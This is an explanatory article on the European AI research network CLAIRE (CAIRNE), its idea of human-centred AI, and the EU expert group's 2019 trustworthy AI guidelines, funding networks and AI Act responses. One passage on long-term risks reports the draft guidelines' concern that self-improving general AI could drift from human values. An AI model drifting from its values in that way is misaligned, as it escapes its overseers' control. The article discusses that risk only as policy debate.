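# CLAIRE's advocacy for human-centred and trustworthy AI in Europe

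## What CLAIRE is and what it means by human-centred AI

CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, is a non-profit association of European AI research groups. It presses the European Union and national governments to spend more on AI research, and it argues that the AI Europe builds should be "human-centred", which roughly means that it should make people more capable instead of replacing them. Since October 2024 the association has used the acronym CAIRNE.

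Three academics started CLAIRE: Holger Hoos, professor of machine learning at Leiden University; Morten Irgens, vice-rector of Oslo Metropolitan University; and Philipp Slusallek, a scientific director at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They went public on 18 June 2018 with a letter to European and national leaders. DFKI's launch announcement is titled *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*, but CLAIRE's *Press Releases* gives 660 signatories for the same announcement. In April 2018, 25 European countries had pledged to collaborate more on AI research, and two weeks later the European Commission had published a preliminary AI strategy. CAIRNE names both as prompts, along with an earlier open letter by researchers who wanted a European laboratory for machine learning, known as ELLIS.

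The confederation formed six months after the letter. According to CLAIRE's *Updates*, a running log on its website, 117 academic groups from 19 countries joined within a week in December 2018. By June 2020 there were 375 members, which together employed more than 21,000 people and spent over 400 million euros a year on AI research. CAIRNE now counts more than 500 groups in 39 countries. The association itself is much smaller. In mid-2020, a few months after it became a legal entity under Belgian law, CLAIRE had 15 support staff and had raised 1.58 million euros in sponsorship for its first two and a half years. It sells no AI products, but it has the standing to speak for a large part of the profession.

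Nine governments have written letters of support: Italy in November 2018, then Belgium, Czechia, Slovakia, Luxembourg, Spain, Finland, Greece and the Netherlands in 2019. France and Germany are not among them. At the end of 2019 CLAIRE expected two more letters within weeks, but CAIRNE's page still lists nine.

After using the name "CLAIRE" for five years, the association learned that someone else held a trademark on it and changed its acronym on its lawyers' advice. L3S, a member institute, dates the change to 1 October 2024. The change was unrelated to policy, and the association's full name and mission stayed the same.

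### The 2018 vision

In *A European Vision for AI*, the document behind CLAIRE's launch, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek set out three aims for European AI research and innovation: it should be among the best in the world, cover all of AI and all of Europe, and focus strongly on human-centred AI.

CLAIRE wants Europe to be among the best in AI partly for commercial reasons, since Europe has markets to secure and researchers to keep. Its aim covers "all of Europe" because talent was already scarce and the effort had to draw on strong groups wherever they were. CLAIRE's idea of Europe also extends beyond the EU. One of its founders worked in Oslo, and in February 2019 more than 450 experts and stakeholders signed a CLAIRE open letter calling for close cooperation with the United Kingdom whatever the outcome of Brexit.

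To hold the network together, Hoos and colleagues proposed a central hub modelled in part on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Slusallek had suggested a "CERN for AI" before CLAIRE existed, and others had argued that AI research needed scale. Hill's *Why we need a CERN for AI* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said automated machine reading would be "a lifetime of work for any single university lab". The hub would have a data and computing centre of "Google-scale", robotics laboratories and test sites for uses such as autonomous transport. It would have visiting researchers but no permanent scientific staff, so that it would not draw them away from the laboratories it was meant to serve. CLAIRE's short summary of the plan put the total funding "in the same ballpark as CERN" for at least ten years. Nobody has built the hub, but CAIRNE's current page, *A European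 Vision for AI*, still advocates it. The page describes the hub as "centralized", whereas the founders had stressed that it would be more distributed than CERN. In December 2026, Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that seven European countries had launched a similar project, EFAI, a non-profit AI research laboratory with public computing time and 800 million euros of private commitments over five years.

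### The definition, clause by clause

The 2018 document devotes only one paragraph to "human-centred AI", though much of CLAIRE's argument depends on the phrase. Hoos and colleagues begin the paragraph with their worry that AI may bring more bias, inequity, manipulation, invasion of privacy and job loss. They then say what research and deployment should concentrate on instead.

CLAIRE's vision document puts "augmenting human capabilities, rather than replacing them" first, but people associated with CLAIRE have never quite agreed on what AI should not replace. At the launch, Hoos spoke of human intelligence rather than capabilities, as do CLAIRE's FAQ and a statement the association published in 2023. Frank van Harmelen, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and an early supporter, told DFKI that he wanted machines "that collaborate with people instead of replacing them". These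 differences matter because a tool can replace one of these things without replacing the others. A spreadsheet takes over the capability of adding up long columns without replacing the accountant, while a lift with buttons replaces a lift attendant but hardly any intelligence. Most useful tools would fail a strict test against replacing capabilities. A principle against replacing people would be about jobs, and the founders list job loss as a risk but never promise to prevent it.

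The next phrase, "compensating for human bias and limitations", presents AI as a corrective. People get tired, overlook things and judge unfairly, and a machine might help them do better. This fits poorly with the talk of augmenting, because compensating for something a person does badly often means having the machine take it over. Hoos and colleagues give no rule for deciding between the two. They also count increased bias among the dangers of AI, so the corrective may itself be biased. CLAIRE partly addresses this in its FAQ, which adds that human-centred AI must avoid hidden bias and discrimination.

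The founders also say that AI should serve and protect values "of core importance to European societies". They do not list these values in that paragraph, but cite a March 2018 strategy note from the European Political Strategy Centre, the Commission's in-house think tank. Individuals around CLAIRE named specific values. Irgens listed transparency, fairness and social compatibility, while Boi Faltings of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology listed fairness, truthfulness and privacy. In Riksen (2018), *Toward a Vibrant and Exciting AI Scene*, an interview with Hoos and van Harmelen, van Harmelen asked for fairness, accuracy, confidentiality and transparency. Fairness is the only word on all three lists, though some of the other values are similar in meaning. A developer could not learn from these lists what to protect, or what to give up when privacy and transparency conflict.

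The paragraph ends with researchers' duty to understand, anticipate and address the ethical, legal and social aspects of their work. EU funding programmes call this Responsible Research and Innovation. This duty is the easiest part to act on, because a laboratory can quickly bring in a lawyer or a sociologist. CLAIRE itself formed an advisory group of nine experts on these questions. The duty also guarantees the least about the result, since a team can carefully study a system's social effects and still build a bad system.

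The FAQ defines human-centred AI more fully, as AI that is based on human values and judgement and on fundamental rights, and that is transparent, explainable, fair and "socially compatible". The definition also calls for its makers to consider carefully the disruptions it can cause. Some of these are at least properties one could look for in a finished system.

### Why "all of AI"

One might expect an argument about human values to be neutral about technique. CLAIRE's is not, and the link runs through explanation.

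Machine learning systems extract patterns from data. They may classify an image or a loan application very accurately, but the basis for each answer is spread across a great many numerical settings, so a person who wants to contest it has little to examine. In the older tradition of automated reasoning, people write down facts and rules explicitly, and a program derives conclusions from them in steps that people can inspect. Hoos and colleagues hold that explanations, and a deep understanding of things like language and images, are essential if people are to trust machines. If so, a Europe that funded only machine learning would neglect much of what human-centred AI needs. They therefore list many fields to support, from knowledge representation, planning and optimisation to robotics and computer vision.

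Supporters illustrated the argument with examples, many of them in CLAIRE's *Quotes*. Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven pointed out that a self-driving car has to comply with traffic regulations and must therefore reason about them. Giuseppe De Giacomo of Sapienza University in Rome wanted to keep systems that reprogram themselves under specifications and oversight that humans can understand. CLAIRE also cited industry, where engineers use automated reasoning to build complex and reliable computer hardware, including the specialised chips on which machine learning runs.

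The signatories also had a personal interest in this argument. They came from all areas of AI, and many stood to lose if the money went to only one. ELLIS was already making the case for machine learning, while Europe was strong across the older fields. Self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the argument against what has happened since.

The next leap forward in AI came from large generative models such as ChatGPT, which are machine learning on an enormous scale, rather than from combining learning with reasoning, as CLAIRE's FAQ said many experts were convinced it would. In *AI made in Europe*, from June 2023, CLAIRE asked for immediate investment in generative AI, which it said European funding did not cover well. Its point about trust has held up better. In the same statement, CLAIRE complained that companies and public bodies were adopting generative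 systems whose weaknesses and limitations nobody understood well, which is more or less what its founders had feared. More work on symbolic reasoning would not necessarily have solved that problem.

### The proposed AI manifesto

In the same paragraph on human-centred AI, Hoos and colleagues wrote that, as scientists who knew how disruptive their technology was, they needed to issue principles for its responsible use, as physicists had done in 1955 with the Russell-Einstein manifesto. That manifesto was a warning about the need to avoid war in the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell presented it to the press in London on 9 July that year. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had died that spring. According to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, it led directly to the scientists' conference at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957.

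Besides warning, the "AI manifesto" was to set limits on responsible use and anticipate the consequences of both deploying specialised AI systems and creating "general, human-level AI". It would also define how to assess, quantitatively and qualitatively, whether a given system kept within the limits. This last aim is by far the most ambitious because, unlike an appeal to conscience, a compliance test needs agreed quantities, thresholds and someone to do the measuring.

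CLAIRE appears never to have issued the manifesto it proposed. Its log from June 2018 to October 2021 lists open letters on Brexit and research budgets, responses to Commission consultations, and a new website, but no manifesto. The 2023 statement doesn't mention one, and the proposal no longer appears on CAIRNE's vision page. A likely reason, though nobody at CLAIRE seems to have given it, is that the effort went into the Commission's ethics guidelines instead. The Commission's own expert group on AI, which included six CLAIRE supporters, first met nine days after CLAIRE's launch and took on the task of writing them.

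The founders mention general, human-level AI only in the manifesto passage of the 2018 document. They also left the subject out of their 2023 statement, which they wrote half a year after ChatGPT's release.

### AI for Good and AI for All

On 9 December 2019, at the opening of its headquarters in The Hague, CLAIRE announced two further principles, "AI for Good" and "AI for All", as its core values. To CLAIRE, AI for Good means developing and using AI to benefit humanity and the ecosystem it lives in, for example by making progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets in areas such as poverty, health and climate. AI for All means that AI should benefit everyone, including companies of all sizes and in all sectors, public bodies, non-governmental organisations and individual citizens.

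CLAIRE's anniversary report of June 2020 refers to citizens "across Europe", but the page for its headquarters refers to citizens "across Europe and the world". The difference matters because CLAIRE's main demand is that Europe build AI for Europe, and CLAIRE has not explained it. According to CLAIRE, the announced commitment to the two values also led directly to substantial funding of the headquarters by the Dutch interior ministry.

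CLAIRE tends to group its slogans together, and the 2023 statement presents human-centred AI, AI for Good and AI for All as a single promise, although they concern different things. "Human-centred", at least in its clause about augmenting, concerns the relation between a person and a machine working on the same task. AI for Good is about the purpose of the work, and AI for All is about who benefits.

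A system can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. Software that helps a currency trader think more clearly augments its user but does little for the Sustainable Development Goals. A program that scans satellite images for illegal logging with no analyst involved serves an excellent purpose but doesn't augment anyone in particular. A diagnostic aid that doctors love but only a few private clinics can afford is human-centred and good for health, yet falls short of AI for All.

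### A test case from radiology

Van Harmelen told Riksen that the term "artificial intelligence" suggests replacement, "as if we won't need radiologists anymore" because computers recognise tumours so much better. He preferred "hybrid intelligence", in which people and machines combine their strengths. The radiology example below uses an invented hospital and invented figures.

Ten radiologists at a hospital read 60,000 scans a year, 6,000 each. The hospital buys a tool that marks suspicious areas on a scan and estimates how likely it is that something is wrong. At first it keeps all ten radiologists. They study each scan, look at the tool's marks, and decide. They catch some tumours they would have missed, and they spend any time they save on difficult cases. CLAIRE has this kind of use in mind, where the tool adds to people's capabilities and compensates for their limitations, and people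 make the final decision.

New management then uses the same tool, with its code unchanged, to clear the half of the scans that the tool rates as normal, and no radiologist sees them. The other 30,000 scans need only five people at the old pace, so five lose their jobs. This is replacement under any of CLAIRE's wordings.

Under this definition, whether AI is "human-centred" depends on how an institution organises the work around the software, because the software was identical in both cases. Hoos and colleagues wrote of "research and deployment", which in principle covers the hospital. But CLAIRE's members are mostly research laboratories, and the laboratory that built the tool has no say in the hospital's staffing.

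Management could instead have had a radiologist read every scan and make every decision, using the tool's marks to read 12,000 scans a year instead of 6,000. Five radiologists would again be enough for 60,000 scans, and five posts would go. Every remaining radiologist would work with augmented capabilities, and no machine would decide anything alone. The hospital would comply with a rule that AI must not replace human capabilities or human intelligence, but not with a rule that it must not replace people. The FAQ's demand for careful consideration of disruptions would require someone to think about the five radiologists who left, but would not require anyone to keep them.

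The clause about limitations makes the question even harder. If the tool, working alone, misses fewer tumours among the apparently normal scans than the radiologists did, then compensating for human limitations is a reason to let it clear those scans, since this could save patients' lives. But doing so would conflict with the wish to keep people in the work, which protects livelihoods and human judgement. In a region with no radiologists, the tool could work alone without displacing anyone, and the principle of AI for All would be a strong reason to install it.

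To check whether a hospital complied, one would first have to decide whether to count scans that a person has looked at, staff jobs, or tumours found. The manifesto should have settled this, and CLAIRE has not published an answer since.

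## Trustworthy AI and the EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines

The European Commission appointed the 52 members of its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, choosing them from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer groups and elsewhere. It asked the group for ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and for separate advice to governments on policy and investment. The group published draft guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019.

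The key term in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) was "trustworthy AI", but the draft also described a "human-centric" approach, which treats AI as a means to human well-being and never as an end in itself. The experts thought AI had to be trustworthy to serve that purpose, because people will not use a technology they distrust. They also hoped that ethics would give Europe "a unique brand of AI" and make it more competitive.

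### Lawful, ethical and robust

According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page that summarises the final text, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with all applicable laws. Ethical AI also respects ethical principles, including any that the law doesn't enforce. Robust AI works reliably, both technically and in the setting where people use it, because a well-intentioned system can still cause harm. For example, a tumour detector could be lawful and serve an excellent purpose but not be robust because it misreads scans from a newer machine.

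The draft had only two components, because the experts had put law and ethics together under "ethical purpose". Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group, describes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) what changed after a six-week consultation brought in more than 500 comments. Many commenters complained that the draft blurred legal and ethical duties, so a small legal task force separated them. Another objection was that only people can deserve trust, not machines. The group responded by applying the word to the whole arrangement around a system, including the people who build and run it. On that reading, an assessment has to cover how a hospital reorganises its radiologists' work, even if the software stays the same.

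The ethical component rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system reached its result and who answers for it. The group derived them from fundamental rights in EU and international law. The draft had five principles, which the experts took from AI4People, a project whose lead author was the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. AI4People borrowed four of them from medical ethics and added explicability. The group left beneficence, or "do good", out of the final list, and Smuha counts it among the points that members disputed most. Eight months after the group dropped it, CLAIRE made "AI for Good" one of its core values.

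Principles can conflict, and the draft offered "no set way" of dealing with this. The final text has a section on trade-offs, which treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. It also states that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. This is more guidance than CLAIRE offers, but it still leaves most conflicts to the developers' judgement.

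### The seven requirements beside CLAIRE's definition

The group derived seven requirements from the principles, down from ten in the draft. The table pairs each requirement with the closest idea in CLAIRE's texts.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Closest idea in CLAIRE's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and keep control of the system | Augmenting people; respect for human judgement |
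| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan | None in its definition |
| Privacy and data governance | Its makers protect personal data, check data quality and control access | Invasion of privacy as a danger of AI |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know that they are dealing with a machine | Transparent, explainable AI |
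| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all; its makers involve those it affects | Fairness; no hidden bias; "AI for All" |
| Societal and environmental well-being | AI benefits all people, including future generations, and is environmentally friendly | "AI for Good"; social compatibility |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress | None in its definition |

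CLAIRE's omission of safety is odd, since its supporters had argued that automated reasoning helps engineers build reliable systems. Accountability is largely a matter for courts, auditors and managers, and CLAIRE, as a network of laboratories, may have considered it outside its role.

CLAIRE's preference for augmenting people also appears in the guidelines. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a blog summary, quotes the final text as asking for systems that "augment, complement and empower" human skills. CLAIRE contrasted augmenting people with replacing them or their abilities, while the expert group contrasted it with coercing, deceiving or manipulating them. A machine that openly takes over someone's job therefore goes against CLAIRE's principle but not against that sentence in the guidelines.

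The oversight requirement also leaves room for replacement. The group accepted three arrangements: a person who can step in at every decision ("human-in-the-loop"), a person who monitors the system as it runs ("human-on-the-loop"), and a person who decides whether and how to use it ("human-in-command"). A hospital that lets an AI tool clear half its scans could arguably comply by having a radiologist monitor the tool's errors. In the draft, the experts wanted more testing and stricter governance for systems with more autonomy. That seems a sensible way to handle the hospital's case, and CLAIRE's definition includes no similar requirement.

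CLAIRE has a detailed research programme, whereas the experts called only in general terms for research to help developers meet the requirements.

CLAIRE and the expert group also differ over where AI should come from. In their draft, the experts promoted "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", echoing the Commission. Commenters found this too narrow because they thought an ethical framework should cover every system used in Europe, wherever its makers are. Building AI in Europe is a large part of CLAIRE's aim. But trustworthiness alone does not justify building a European system if an American one can meet all seven requirements.

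### The assessment list

The guidelines' third and last chapter turns each requirement into questions for developers and users to ask about their own systems. The group had hoped to test the questions on real cases before publishing them, but its nine-month deadline made this impossible. Organisations tested the questions between June and December 2019, and in July 2020 the group released a final version, ALTAI, as a document and a prototype web tool.

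ALTAI is the closest Europe came to the compliance test that CLAIRE's founders had wanted in their manifesto. But organisations use it to assess themselves, and no outsider has to check their answers. The experts had warned in the draft that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes". That is a fair warning against complacency, but it also makes it hard to say when a system has failed.

### "Ethics washing" and the replies

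The list and the guidelines are both voluntary, and most of the criticism started from that fact. When the guidelines came out, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the expert group, made a charge of "ethics washing" in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. The term means adopting ethical principles to avoid binding law. Metzinger had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and he objected that the group had reduced them to "critical concerns". In the draft, these concerns included the mass scoring of citizens and weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The experts admitted in the draft that they disagreed about how far each was a concern.

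The digital rights organisation Access Now wanted enforceable law. In its *Laying down the law on AI*, Fanny Hidvegi, who also sat on the expert group, and Daniel Leufer welcomed the guidelines' basis in human rights. But they pointed out that the group had included lawfulness in its definition of trustworthy AI and then left the legal component out of the guidelines. They argued that a breach of an ethical principle is easy to dismiss as collateral damage, whereas human rights come with standards and institutions to enforce them. They asked the Commission to map the laws that already applied to AI, update them where necessary and set red lines. They saw a place for open-ended reflection, but only after an organisation had met every legal requirement.

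Hidvegi and Leufer also complained that most of the people the Commission had appointed represented business. The European Commission (2022) later counted 23 people from industry among the group's final 50 members, along with 17 academics, six people from civil society and four from public bodies. The membership had changed somewhat over time, but on these figures business was the largest bloc but fell short of a majority. The substance of the complaint was that business outnumbered civil society, which it still did by almost four to one.

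Smuha replies that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no camp could impose its views on the others. This is only partly reassuring, because seeking consensus also lets a large camp hold out against whatever it dislikes, and red lines are an obvious example of what can be lost that way. The rules did allow a vote if consensus failed, and any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but no member did.

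She is more persuasive about the law. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and expert groups cannot make binding rules anyway. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had promised not to pass new ones. In its June 2019 policy recommendations, the same group urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. A group that wanted ethics in place of law would probably not have asked for that, and the EU later passed a binding AI Act.

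Floridi, who discloses in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* that he was a member of the expert group, defends the guidelines on other grounds. He argues that obeying the law is not enough, because leaving a medical decision entirely to an algorithm, without supervision or explanation, might be legal and still be wrong. He concedes that the guidelines are not very original. More than 70 sets of AI principles already existed, and there was a risk that companies would pick whichever ones justified their existing behaviour. Floridi thinks an authoritative European benchmark solves this problem, but it is hard to see why it would as long as the benchmark is voluntary and companies can still choose other principles.

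He also answers critics who say that Europe cannot lead in ethical AI unless it first leads in AI. He replies that innovating first and fixing the problems later is costly and could provoke a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. The experts had partly conceded the critics' point in their draft by writing that Europe could spread its ethical approach only if it was competitive. CLAIRE relies on much the same idea when it argues for more research money.

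### Long-term risks

The expert group disagreed about advanced AI more than any other subject. In the draft, the experts named three possible developments: machines with subjective experience, machines that make moral judgements and act on them autonomously, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. They warned in a footnote that self-improving AI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The experts placed all three developments in "the very distant future", a common view in 2018, but argued that a small chance of very great harm justified spending resources on reducing the uncertainty. They also told readers that they had not agreed on this passage.

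Members of the expert group continued to argue about long-term risks until the last hour of their last meeting. According to Smuha, they widely accepted that such risks deserved assessment, but disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents were among them. Members often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. The final guidelines keep a short paragraph that calls for regular assessment of long-term concerns. The examples moved to a footnote, with a remark that many people consider them unrealistic.

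CLAIRE's founders intended their manifesto to cover human-level AI, but neither CLAIRE nor the expert group seems to have set any limits on such AI.

### CLAIRE's part in the guidelines

CLAIRE was well connected in the group. By its own count, it had six "key supporters" there at the start and ten supporters by February 2019. Slusallek, one of CLAIRE's three founders, was a member, as was Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, who later joined CLAIRE's extended core team. The increase is weak evidence that CLAIRE influenced the Commission, which had already chosen the members the previous June. More likely, existing members came to support CLAIRE, or CLAIRE began to count more than its "key" supporters.

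CLAIRE also responded to the draft as an organisation, running a three-week consultation during which nine advisers on ethical, legal and social issues analysed it and wrote an official response. By 1 February 2019 CLAIRE had submitted the response through the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum, where many people in the CLAIRE community posted their own comments. CLAIRE's *Informal Advisory Groups* includes an undated list of ten such advisers. Four belonged to the expert group: Floridi, Virginia Dignum, Francesca Rossi and Barry O'Sullivan, who was its vice-chair according to University College Cork's *Barry O'Sullivan, FAAAI, FEurAI, MRIA*. If the nine all came from this list, at least three were reviewing their own group's draft.

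CLAIRE published its vision six months before the draft guidelines, but that timing does not show that it shaped them. The European Commission's call for members in March 2018, three months before CLAIRE's launch, already included ethics guidelines in its timetable. CAIRNE acknowledges that the Commission's April strategy was one of the things that prompted CLAIRE. The experts credited AI4People and an EU advisory body on ethics as sources for their principles. They also listed the six earlier sets of principles that AI4People had analysed, which included the Montreal Declaration and a House of Lords report but not CLAIRE's vision. Smuha's account of the changes made after the consultation does not credit CLAIRE with any of them.

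Individuals are a more plausible route. Floridi, Dignum, Rossi, Raja Chatila and Peggy Valcke all co-wrote AI4People and appear on CLAIRE's lists of advisers. But AI4People was a separate project, and they would presumably have brought the same ideas to Brussels without CLAIRE.

Evidence that the guidelines influenced CLAIRE is easier to find than evidence of the reverse. TAILOR, a research network that Heintz coordinates and CLAIRE helped set up, has "Trustworthy AI" in its full name. Its handbook entry *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* credits the guidelines with having "set the stage for Trustworthy AI". By the end of 2019, CLAIRE was writing about "human-centred, trustworthy AI" as if it were a single idea.

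## How CLAIRE applied its values to research funding and AI law

In March 2020 the European Commission awarded 50 million euros to five consortia under ICT-48, a funding call meant to link Europe's strongest AI research centres. CLAIRE members coordinated four of the five. Three were the research networks TAILOR, Humane-AI-Net and AI4Media. Hoos led the fourth, VISION, which coordinated between the networks and the Commission. ELLIS, the machine-learning network, led the fifth, ELISE.

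Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of "seed funding"* credits the result to CLAIRE, but a project coordinated by a CLAIRE member did not necessarily reflect CLAIRE's aims. CLAIRE had more than 350 member groups by then, and several also belonged to ELISE. In 2019 CLAIRE still listed HumanE AI, apparently the forerunner of Humane-AI-Net, as an outside organisation it was in contact with. TAILOR and VISION are better evidence of what CLAIRE wanted from public money, because CLAIRE put those two bids forward as its own.

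The sum was small. The networks were to run for at least three years, so it came to at most 17 million euros a year, about 4% of what CLAIRE's members already spent on AI research. CLAIRE had called the funding "very limited" and hoped it would lead to more.

Competition for funding was also hard to reconcile with the promise to serve all of Europe. Fourteen consortia applied to run research networks and only four succeeded, which left many laboratories without this funding. Both of CLAIRE's bids included ways to involve outsiders, and TAILOR had a "connectivity fund" for this purpose.

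### What TAILOR set out to do

TAILOR's researchers wanted to build a scientific foundation for trustworthy AI by combining learning, optimisation and reasoning. Their research programme applied the "all of AI" argument made by CLAIRE's founders.

Combining the three techniques makes more of a system open to inspection, but not all of it. Suppose a hospital uses them to schedule operations. A learned model predicts from past records how long each operation will take. An optimiser searches for the timetable that lets the hospital treat the most patients. A reasoning program checks the timetable against written rules, such as a limit on surgeons' hours. A surgeon who asks why she lost her Friday slot can see which rule was responsible. She will learn much less about why the model predicted that her operation would take four hours, because the model is as opaque as before.

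TAILOR began as a network of 54 research centres in 20 countries, led by Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University. Besides the connectivity fund, it planned a research roadmap, five basic research programmes, and exchanges and joint supervision of doctoral students. At its first workshop, in September 2020, researchers gave 36 talks on five themes. Luc De Raedt and Giuseppe De Giacomo, who had both argued for reasoning when CLAIRE was new, chaired two of the themes. TAILOR also produced a handbook of trustworthy AI.

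### The dispute with ELLIS

CLAIRE and ELLIS nearly made a joint bid for the ICT-48 money. CLAIRE published a long account in December 2019, drawing on its own notes and emails, after its supporters asked why the joint bid fell through. CLAIRE is therefore the source for both sides' reasons, including ELLIS's.

CLAIRE had invited ELLIS to work with it on a research network and on the coordination project. In early July 2019 the ELLIS board replied that it preferred to concentrate on its own research bid but was willing to explore a merger. It also said it had found nobody to help with the coordination project. CLAIRE tried again in August. Arnold Smeulders and Sami Kaski then negotiated for ELLIS, and Heintz and Hoos for CLAIRE.

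ELLIS proposed a merged network with equal representation for both sides. CLAIRE was ready to agree if the network kept "a highly visible focus on human-centred, trustworthy AI". It also required either a share in the coordinator's role or Heintz in charge, because it considered its own bid broader and further advanced. EU rules allowed only one coordinating institution, which made sharing the role difficult. According to CLAIRE, ELLIS appeared not to want the focus on human-centred, trustworthy AI and would not consider Linköping as coordinator.

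ELLIS then proposed what CLAIRE calls the "room in your house" plan, under which ELLIS would control one TAILOR work package with a sizeable budget. CLAIRE had misgivings but accepted in full on 14 September. Five days later ELLIS withdrew the offer. It explained much later that the plan had depended on securing similar arrangements in several projects, which it had failed to do.

This is the clearest case of CLAIRE trying to write its vocabulary into a deal, but it is weak evidence that the two sides split over values. The first round of talks broke down over both the theme and the coordinator's role, and even CLAIRE's account doesn't show which mattered more. CLAIRE could also easily insist on the theme, which was already in TAILOR's title, whereas only one side could lead the network. If ELLIS's explanation is right, the second round failed for reasons unrelated to human-centred AI.

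Both sides won funding anyway, and the quarrel did not last. By December 2019 CLAIRE thought that ELLIS had embraced human-centred, trustworthy AI after all. In September 2020 the two networks and EurAI, the European association for AI, jointly opposed cuts to the EU's research budget. In May 2021 the three were among the five founders of Adra, which signed a partnership with the Commission worth 2.6 billion euros up to 2030, half of it private money.

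### AI for Good in practice

CLAIRE's "AI for Good" work relied more on volunteers than on grants. On 20 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it launched a task force to help health authorities and governments. More than 150 researchers joined, working in groups on subjects such as medical images, bioinformatics, people's movements, robotics, and the scheduling of scarce resources. They collected and organised material for others to use and supported new projects. Hoos told Leiden University that scientists also needed a clear message from the authorities before they could start. Such work depends on health services to supply the data and decide whether to use the results.

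In December 2020 CLAIRE began a series with AIhub, a non-profit website where AI researchers explain their work to the public. The series was to use interviews, research summaries and videos to cover research related to one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals each month, beginning with health and well-being. CLAIRE also held workshops on climate and earth observation with the European Space Agency.

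These projects fit the label "AI for Good", but they did not require CLAIRE to turn anything down. A stricter commitment would affect which projects laboratories refuse, or which work they stop to make room for climate research.

### Ten recommendations on the 2020 white paper

On 19 February 2020, the Commission published a white paper on AI, a policy document that invites comment before any legislation. CLAIRE was delighted and said in the DFKI press release *CLAIRE, the world's largest network for artificial intelligence research, welcomes new EU plan* that the Commission had adopted "all key parts" of CLAIRE's 2018 vision, including a "lighthouse" research centre much like its CERN for AI. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, welcomed the proposal to regulate AI according to risk and called the plan "measured and well-reflected".

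Van den Hoven and Heintz then led the work on CLAIRE's formal response. AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) gives all ten recommendations, of which six are mainly about money, research capacity and industry. CLAIRE asked the Commission to:

- match regulation with swift and substantial investment, including in foundational research;
- simplify funding, and direct it to researchers with a record of excellence or demonstrated potential;
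- focus "AI made in Europe" on AI for Good and AI for All, with public research on a scale that could compete with large American and Chinese companies;
- coordinate innovation across Europe and take more account of entrepreneurs and private capital;
- encourage established industries to adopt AI and invest in it;
- choose the lighthouse centre's site on politically neutral criteria, give it large-scale computing, and avoid permanently drawing talent away from where Europe needs it most.

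Two more recommendations, both about society, were to teach the public how AI affects them and to build on earlier EU work on responsible research. The remaining two were about the content of the law.

One of these was about the definition of AI. CLAIRE wanted it to cover systems that "exhibit key aspects of behaviour considered as intelligent in humans", and warned that an unusual definition would misdirect both subsidies and rules. This approach is sensible for subsidies, since an AI research fund should not pay for ordinary databases. It is riskier for rules, because a simple points formula that decides who gets a welfare payment can treat people as unfairly as a neural network, and few people would call it intelligent.

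CLAIRE's most demanding request in the name of trustworthiness was for "Ethics by Design", which means building ethical requirements into a system from the start, as engineers already did with privacy and safety. To secure this, CLAIRE called for standards, metrics and legislation, along with institutions to audit, inspect and certify AI. These proposals went well beyond the expert group's voluntary self-assessment and supplied much of the accountability missing from CLAIRE's own definition.

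### The 2021 feedback on the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, together with a revised plan for coordinating AI investment with national governments. In August CLAIRE responded to both in a single document, which raised five major issues and twelve specific concerns and made fourteen recommendations. CLAIRE supported the aim of protecting citizens' rights while encouraging innovation, and thought the Act was well meant. But it concluded that the Act would not bring the intended benefits and would create "downsides of serious concern". It considered the plan's goals achievable but its funding too low for Europe to lead in AI, and saw a major risk that Europe would fall further behind.

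CLAIRE built this feedback on its white paper response, so the definition of AI was probably among its concerns. Other research bodies raised it. According to the Jagiellonian University, the Guild, a network of research universities, argued that the Commission's definition could cover technologies that are not AI.

CLAIRE's criticism of the draft AI Act was not necessarily inconsistent with its campaign for trustworthy AI. It had already asked for legislation and certification, so it can't have objected to binding rules as such. People who wanted stronger protection also criticised the draft. EDRi (2021), a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the Commission's proposal but doubted that it protected fundamental rights well enough.

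CLAIRE argued that regulation and investment have to come together. In its white paper response, it wrote that Europe could lead the way in regulating AI only if it also led in the technology itself, and in 2023 it made a similar complaint about regulation without innovation. The argument is more convincing as a claim about knowledge, because regulators need methods from research to test a system for hidden bias. It is not convincing as a claim about protecting people, since a country can require safe cars without making any.

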